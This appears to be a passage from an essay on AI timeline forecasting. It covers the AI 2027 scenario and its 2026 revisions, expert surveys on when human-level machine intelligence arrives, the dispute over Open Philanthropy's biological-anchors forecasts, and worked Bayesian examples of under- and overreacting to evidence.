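Some forecasts have erred in the other direction, and the best known is *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year. At the end of 2025 the group postponed its dates. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, it expected autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said that events were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario.

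The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median date was later, so the delay is a smaller failure than it seems. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion.

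The group then reversed direction. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. They made the change partly because METR's measurements were rising faster than they had assumed, and partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

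In November they changed much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. It would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimate would put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless somebody deliberately slows things down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would dismiss its human researchers to keep.

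Their dates moved later in one year and earlier in the next, which is a better sign than a long series of revisions in one direction. But the November forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, and events haven't tested it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting. He also thinks many of the recent revisions were overdue, because the companies had already described how fast their internal work was moving.

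### The date for HLMI

Surveys of AI researchers have tracked the long forecasts themselves. The most recent one reached its respondents in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its main figures, and the earlier ones come from Grace and colleagues:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Distance at the time | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
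|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

Other accounts differ by a few years. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, and Levermore gives 2056 for 2016 because he uses the plain median of the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the respondents' curves requires choices that can change the result, so a gap of a year or two between surveys isn't meaningful.

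The forecast fell by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, far more than that. Fourteen months separated the two surveys, and ChatGPT came out between them. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the change in the sample does not explain the drop.

Over the same period, the forecast dates for 32 narrower tasks came only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved later. A 13-year shift in the HLMI date would be strange if respondents had worked out that date from the achievements that lead up to it. ChatGPT seems to have changed their general sense of how far away HLMI was, or how many separate achievements it required, much more than their view of any one task.

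In 2023, researchers' estimates of how far their own area had come since they joined it implied human-level performance in 19 years, sooner than the 24 years they gave for HLMI when asked directly. This is the reverse of Hanson's result. The wording of the question still mattered a great deal. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

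The 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and got responses from about 10% of them. Its organizers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Sarma and colleagues mention that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would be an error in the other direction.

Current forecasts range from next year to the end of the century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the LEAP panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts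 and 2047 among superforecasters. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A system passes a set of tests that includes assembling a Lego set | 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
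| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Full automation of labor | 2098 |

The definitions explain some of this spread but make part of it harder to understand. HLMI has to do manual work and LEAP's AGI doesn't, so LEAP's AGI should come first. But the LEAP experts' date for AGI is eight years later than the researchers' date for HLMI, even though the LEAP experts answered over a year after the researchers and had seen much faster progress than they expected.

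### Slow forecasters who had no winters to remember

Since 2025, AI researchers have forecast faster progress than outsiders, the opposite of what we would expect if memories of the AI winters were the main reason for slow forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and like the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest, they had no memories of the winters. Superforecasters do tend to assume that most things will change slowly, which works well when forecasting politics. This general conservatism is enough to produce forecasts that are too late.

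The timing also fits the winter hypothesis poorly. The 2016 panel was closer to the winters than the 2022 panel, yet its milestone forecasts were better. If the memory of the winters had biased forecasts, the later panel should have done better as that memory faded. Progress sped up between the two surveys, and forecasters who give familiar numbers of years will look well calibrated until that happens.

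The surveys give some support to a narrower version of the hypothesis, that researchers were reluctant specifically about forecasting human-level AI. Between 2016 and 2022, they brought their dates for publishable theorems and the Putnam forward by more than twenty years each, but they moved HLMI by only one year and put full automation of labor 28 years later. The gap between respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America also persisted in 2022 and 2023.

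But researchers then moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years earlier in little more than a year. If the lesson of the AI winters had kept forecasts long, a lesson supposedly passed down for three decades would have had to lose much of its influence within months of ChatGPT's release. That could have happened if the lesson was mostly about which forecasts were respectable, since ChatGPT quickly made short timelines respectable. In that case, many of the earlier long forecasts may have reflected what researchers thought their colleagues believed more than their memory of the winters.

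## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over what forecasters should have known

Some critics say respectability also shaped the forecasts of people who specialised in AI risk. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) directed this charge at Open Philanthropy and its allies in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that they had held bad timelines, reached them by invalid reasoning, and let them control funding. By his account, their position as late as 2020 centred on Cotra's biological anchors report, whose median forecast was about 30 years away, and leaders who disagreed with it mostly thought the date should be later.

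If Yudkowsky is right, this failure is more serious than the one in the surveys, because Open Philanthropy paid people to study the question for years, while many survey respondents had given it little thought.

He asked insiders to correct him, but he set a demanding standard. They had to show that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. A public concession that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 did not count. He compared such a concession to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship telling people heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of sinking within a week. The comparison assumes that the evidence was obvious at the time, which is the point in dispute. A forecast of 10% or more was fairly bold in 2016, when the White House called General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

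### What the insiders replied

Readers also discussed *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong, where one person with some inside knowledge agreed that Open Philanthropy's view in about 2020 amounted to a median estimate of 30 years until AGI. But he and others denied that this estimate had determined the organization's grants. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had written that he gave AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036, and that AI risk would otherwise have been a lower priority. Many staff also thought they could do more good if AGI came early, so they focused their work on that possibility.

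The person who oversaw this work from 2016 to 2022 said that, as of November 2021, he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He now puts it above 50% by about 2031. He accepted that people might call his old timelines bad, depending on how foreseeable they thought the change was. But he knew of very few people who had published equally specific forecasts that now looked better. He also thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action.

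This is a good defence of the grants, but the forecast is still open to criticism. A funder who prepares for a 10% chance of early AGI would probably do much the same for a 30% chance. The figure mattered more to outsiders who adopted it. One commenter recalled that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, although its staff tried to prevent this. A staff member had once refused to tell him what they believed, so that grant-funded researchers would not adjust their views to match.

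The philosopher Toby Ord answered a different part of the charge, that effective altruists in Oxford had bad timelines. In 2017 he had asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each year, without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these, 2034, was Ord's own date. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had put HLMI at 2061.

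Ord's colleagues were informed outsiders, a group missing from the surveys. They could read the same papers as the machine-learning researchers, and they knew about the failed predictions of the 1960s, yet most of them expected AGI within twenty years. So the evidence available in 2017 didn't require a forecast later than 2050, nor did it require a forecast of 2034, since the eight medians span 55 years. The group was tiny, its members had chosen to work at an institute that studied the dangers of advanced technology, and they were forecasting an easier milestone than HLMI.

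William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in the same year. A couple of leading AI safety researchers had argued for five-year timelines because they thought larger networks would keep improving. He now thinks they were right about scaling but expected AGI much too soon. A forecaster who had fully trusted them would have expected AGI in about 2022.

### Forecasts that people kept private

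Another commenter in the LessWrong thread described a 2018 talk hosted by about two people who advised Open Philanthropy or worked closely with it. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, because they feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous.

If this is accurate, public statements from those years understate how many informed people thought AGI might be near. It also shows a reason for silence unrelated to AI winters, since the hosts worried that people would believe them, while a researcher who remembers the winters worries about looking foolish. But the account is one person's memory of an event, and nobody can check it because he would not name the speakers. The account also can't explain the long forecasts in the surveys, whose respondents had less reason to hide their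 views because the results did not identify them.

### One bad number or a bad method?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks biological anchors was a good method with one badly wrong input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimate of how fast companies would raise their spending was close. John Crox later put measured growth rates into an updated version of the model, which gave a date of 2030.

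Her defender on LessWrong said the report's main fault was instead that it left out how AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative. Davidson added this effect in the updated version, published in 2023. Someone who worked on that version said its basic model existed by December 2021, so Open Philanthropy had not waited for ChatGPT to make short timelines acceptable.

Alexander's figures suggest that the omission mattered less than the growth rates. Davidson's addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's corrections made it another 13 years earlier. Alexander also wrote that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, so this effect can't explain why progress had already been faster than the report predicted. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 suggests that the effect has since become important.

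Cotra could not have used growth rates that researchers measured after 2020, but she could have allowed for more uncertainty about them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that her model used single values instead of ranges for some of its most important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. A careful reader could have noticed this fault at the time, and it is closer to overconfidence than to disbelief in progress.

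Yudkowsky had also offered an argument for shorter timelines that did not rely on measurements. He reasoned that if deep learning could produce AGI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. So AGI should come early, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it. Alexander accepts that this reasoning was basically right, although no replacement has appeared. But the argument depends on how often researchers find better methods, and the previous sixty years gave little reason to expect one before the 2050s.

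*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects the whole method. Multiplying several rough guesses can work because some errors cancel. With five independent guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

This fails if one of the guesses has no connection to the question. The essay's example is the anchor based on all the computation that animals performed during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Alexander replies that removing the strange anchors hardly changes the predicted date. The essay answers that readers should have distrusted the other anchors too, because the same process produced them.

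That is a reason to be less confident in 2050, but not by itself a reason to predict an earlier date. Yudkowsky made much the same distinction. He wrote that he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, but that if she insisted he name a direction, her timelines were too long. Her defender in the thread called biological anchors the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. Both could be right, since the best available method may still deserve little trust.

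### Respectable dates

Yudkowsky attributes the error to social influence. He accepts that Open Philanthropy's staff were earnest, but says they did not realise how hard it is to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing beliefs about timelines. A comment on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says that any bureaucracy can produce a 169-page report, and that its sincere author will somehow reach a conclusion that does not shock the bureaucracy. On this account, a better figure for algorithmic progress would not have helped, because Cotra would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable.

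The main evidence for this is her 2022 revision. She moved her date ten years earlier mostly because she had thought about it further, so she could have made many of the same changes in 2020. But she made the revision before ChatGPT, when short timelines were still unusual. She had also been open about how weak her figure for algorithmic progress was, which would be odd if she was protecting a conclusion.

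Professional forecasters' predictions also count against the claim that forecasters adjusted their numbers to please the funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2022 superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Cotra's report had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. If the superforecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have given much higher figures.

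Yudkowsky replied that the superforecasters might have sensed that the funder wanted criticism from the cautious side. He said that Open Philanthropy had once held a contest for challenges to its views and had given all the prize money to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. He conceded that he should now think it somewhat more likely that the superforecasters were honest and simply bad at forecasting AI. If social pressure can push forecasters either towards the funder's view or away from it, almost any forecast would fit the theory.

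The journalist Matthews (2026) recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot* that most people at an effective altruism conference he attended in 2015 wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article warning that a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. He now says he was obviously wrong and gives two reasons for the error.

The first was that only a small community seemed worried. He assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. The second was a bias against anything that resembled "futurism". He thought of himself as a grumpy empiricist. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but he couldn't take seriously the idea of a machine that could outsmart people.

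Neither reason involves an AI winter. The first resembles the smoke-filled room in Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, where people stay seated because nobody else has moved. If enough institutions treat each other's silence as evidence, all of them can stay silent while the evidence grows. The second would make someone dismiss early AGI even if they knew nothing about the field's history.

But both rules often work well, because most small groups with startling predictions are wrong. Matthews mentions the Extropians, futurists whose speculations he says went badly wrong. He now gives much more trust to the people who were right about AI. That is sensible up to a point, but he works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and he is choosing these people with hindsight. In 2015 he would have needed some way to tell them from the Extropians.

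### Whether the long dates have failed at all

Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, still considers Cotra's median of 2050 reasonable for transformative AI as she defined it, and his own median is about 2045. Her definition was software with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution, which she took to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The world economy grows by 2% to 3% a year, so growth would have to reach 20% to 30%, and output would double within about four years.

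AI has had no large effect on economic output, so this definition makes the old forecast look much better than its critics suggest. It also makes the forecast less relevant to AGI, because machines might be able to do most intellectual work years before factories, laws and customers allowed the economy to grow that fast. To try to avoid this problem, the report's definition uses the growth that would occur if people used the software everywhere it was profitable, but nobody can observe that directly.

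Another commenter tried to judge whether Cotra or Yudkowsky had made the better forecast. He guessed that Cotra's median for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone would have been about 2056. Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and a remark of his in 2022 implied a similar date, though both were partly jokes. The commenter judged that Yudkowsky's forecast would prove better if such an AI arrived before 2037, and Cotra's if it arrived later. He gave arrival before 2037 a 55% chance, which puts Yudkowsky only slightly ahead.

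### The charge in numbers

An example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that at the end of 2019 a forecaster considers the claim that scaling present methods will produce HLMI within 25 years. Before looking at the recent evidence, she gives it a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. That is not unusually low, since Davidson's rule for counting failed years gives AGI by any method a 6% chance over that period if the first-year chance was 1/300, and 13% if it was 1/100.

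She then considers three kinds of evidence. The likelihood ratios are invented, and each has to be judged with the earlier evidence already taken into account:

| Evidence by 2019 | Cautious ratio | Bold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Results improve steadily with scale | 3 | 5 |
| Networks fail to generalize | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| The necessary computing power looks unaffordable | 2/3 | 0.9 |
| All three multiplied | 1 | 3.6 |
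| Chance of HLMI from scaling within 25 years | 10% | 29% |

With the cautious ratios, the calculation is

1/9 × 3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/9, or 10%

With the bold ones, it is

1/9 × 5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.4, or 29%

The cautious forecaster tripled her odds because of the scaling results, but the other evidence cancelled the whole increase, so she ended exactly where she began. A critic who saw only her answers would think that she had ignored deep learning. The choice of ratios for the two kinds of bad news accounts for about 60% of the gap between the forecasters on a logarithmic scale. Critics who accuse forecasters of underreacting are therefore largely accusing them of taking the bad news too seriously.

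How defensible each ratio was in 2019 varies:

- **Scaling results.** A ratio of 5 was hard to justify. If the results were almost certain under the hypothesis, they would have needed only about a 20% chance otherwise, yet most sceptics also expected average error to keep falling. Even 3 was fairly generous.
- **Failures to generalize.** A ratio of 1/2 was too harsh. If the failures were almost certain when scaling would not lead to HLMI, it implies that small networks had about an even chance of avoiding them when it would. Small networks were likely to fail in either case, so 0.8 is easier to defend.
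- **Unaffordable computing power.** Both figures were reasonable. Carey's calculation showed that the growth in spending had to slow within a few years, but it also left room for training runs thousands of times larger.

If the first two are 3 and 0.8, and the third is anywhere from 2/3 to 0.9, the final estimate is 15% to 19%. On these judgments, a forecaster who stayed at 10% underreacted, but by less than the critics suggest.

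The starting odds matter as much as the ratios. Someone who began at 5% and used the bold ratios would reach 16%, while someone who began at 20% and used the cautious ones would stay at 20%. Memories of the winters would most naturally affect the starting odds. A person who counted the collapse of expert systems as a second failed attempt at AGI would start too low, and their forecast could still be too long even if they updated correctly on every later result.

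The combined forecast from the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. If the probability rose evenly between those points, it was about 28% within 25 years. That is close to the bold forecaster's answer, not the cautious forecaster's, although the comparison isn't exact because the survey's figure covers HLMI by any method. The accusation fits the White House report and the respondents who put full automation of labor 122 years away much better than it fits the survey's main result.

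### When people underreact and when they overreact

Edwards's experiments with poker chips suggest that people revise their beliefs too little, but later work found that they sometimes revise too much. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied a situation closer to the one AI forecasters faced, in which the underlying process may change unannounced. Subjects saw a series of red and blue balls, drawn at first from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance of a permanent switch to a mostly blue bin. Subjects knew that chance and the contents of both bins, and had to judge how likely it was that the switch had happened.

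Suppose that the first ball is blue. If the chance of a switch is 20% and the bins are 90% one colour and 10% the other, the odds of a switch are

0.20/0.80 × 9 = 2.25, or 69%

If the chance of a switch is only 2% and the bins are 60% one colour and 40% the other, the odds are

0.02/0.98 × 1.5 = 0.03, or 3%

A person who looks mainly at the blue ball might say 30% both times, which would be far too low in the first case and far too high in the second. Massey and Wu found that people underreacted in unstable environments with precise signals and overreacted in stable environments with noisy signals. People paid too much attention to the signal and too little to the system that produced it.

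For AI, the equivalent of a switch would be a change from a period in which every new method eventually stalls to one in which scaling keeps working. The years from 2012 to 2019 look unstable in terms of training compute, which began to double in months instead of about every two years, but AI's trends look stable over a longer period. Alexander counts only two clear breaks, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in the length of tasks AI could complete around 2024. Two breaks in about 70 years implies roughly a 3% chance each year, though someone in 2019 could have known about only the first.

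The scaling curves were measured precisely, but Massey and Wu call a signal precise only when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Even the bold forecaster gives all the scaling results together a likelihood ratio of 5, or about 1.26 a year if spread evenly over seven years. That is like trying to tell apart two bins, one with a 56–44 mix of two colours and the other with the reverse, by drawing one ball a year. For HLMI, the period therefore looks more like a stable environment with noisy signals, in which Massey and Wu's subjects overreacted.

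The researchers' forecasts for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2019, so they show no sign of overreaction. This is only weak evidence that something specific held them back, because AI researchers, unlike the laboratory subjects, had to guess how often switches happened and how much each signal revealed.

After 2020, by contrast, new results came quickly, and many directly showed that machines could do a task the experts had placed years away. For these narrower milestones, the environment was unstable and the signals were clear. The 2022 panel's forecasts were much too slow, as the experiments would predict for such conditions.

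More recent forecasts may have erred in both directions. Wiblin (2026) recalls that short timelines spread widely in the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Later that year, forecasts became even longer than they had been before those models appeared. Such a large reversal within months suggests that many people were reacting to each new signal without asking how much it revealed, although a single reversal can be a correct response to new evidence.

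Forecasters can also count the same evidence more than once. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* imagines someone who keeps hearing that others have started to believe a claim, without learning why. Each conversion is a reason to take the claim more seriously, but if all the converts are responding to the same few results, she can easily become more confident than those results justify. A researcher could have made the same mistake before 2020 by hearing many colleagues say that AGI was far away and treating their shared opinion as many separate pieces of evidence.
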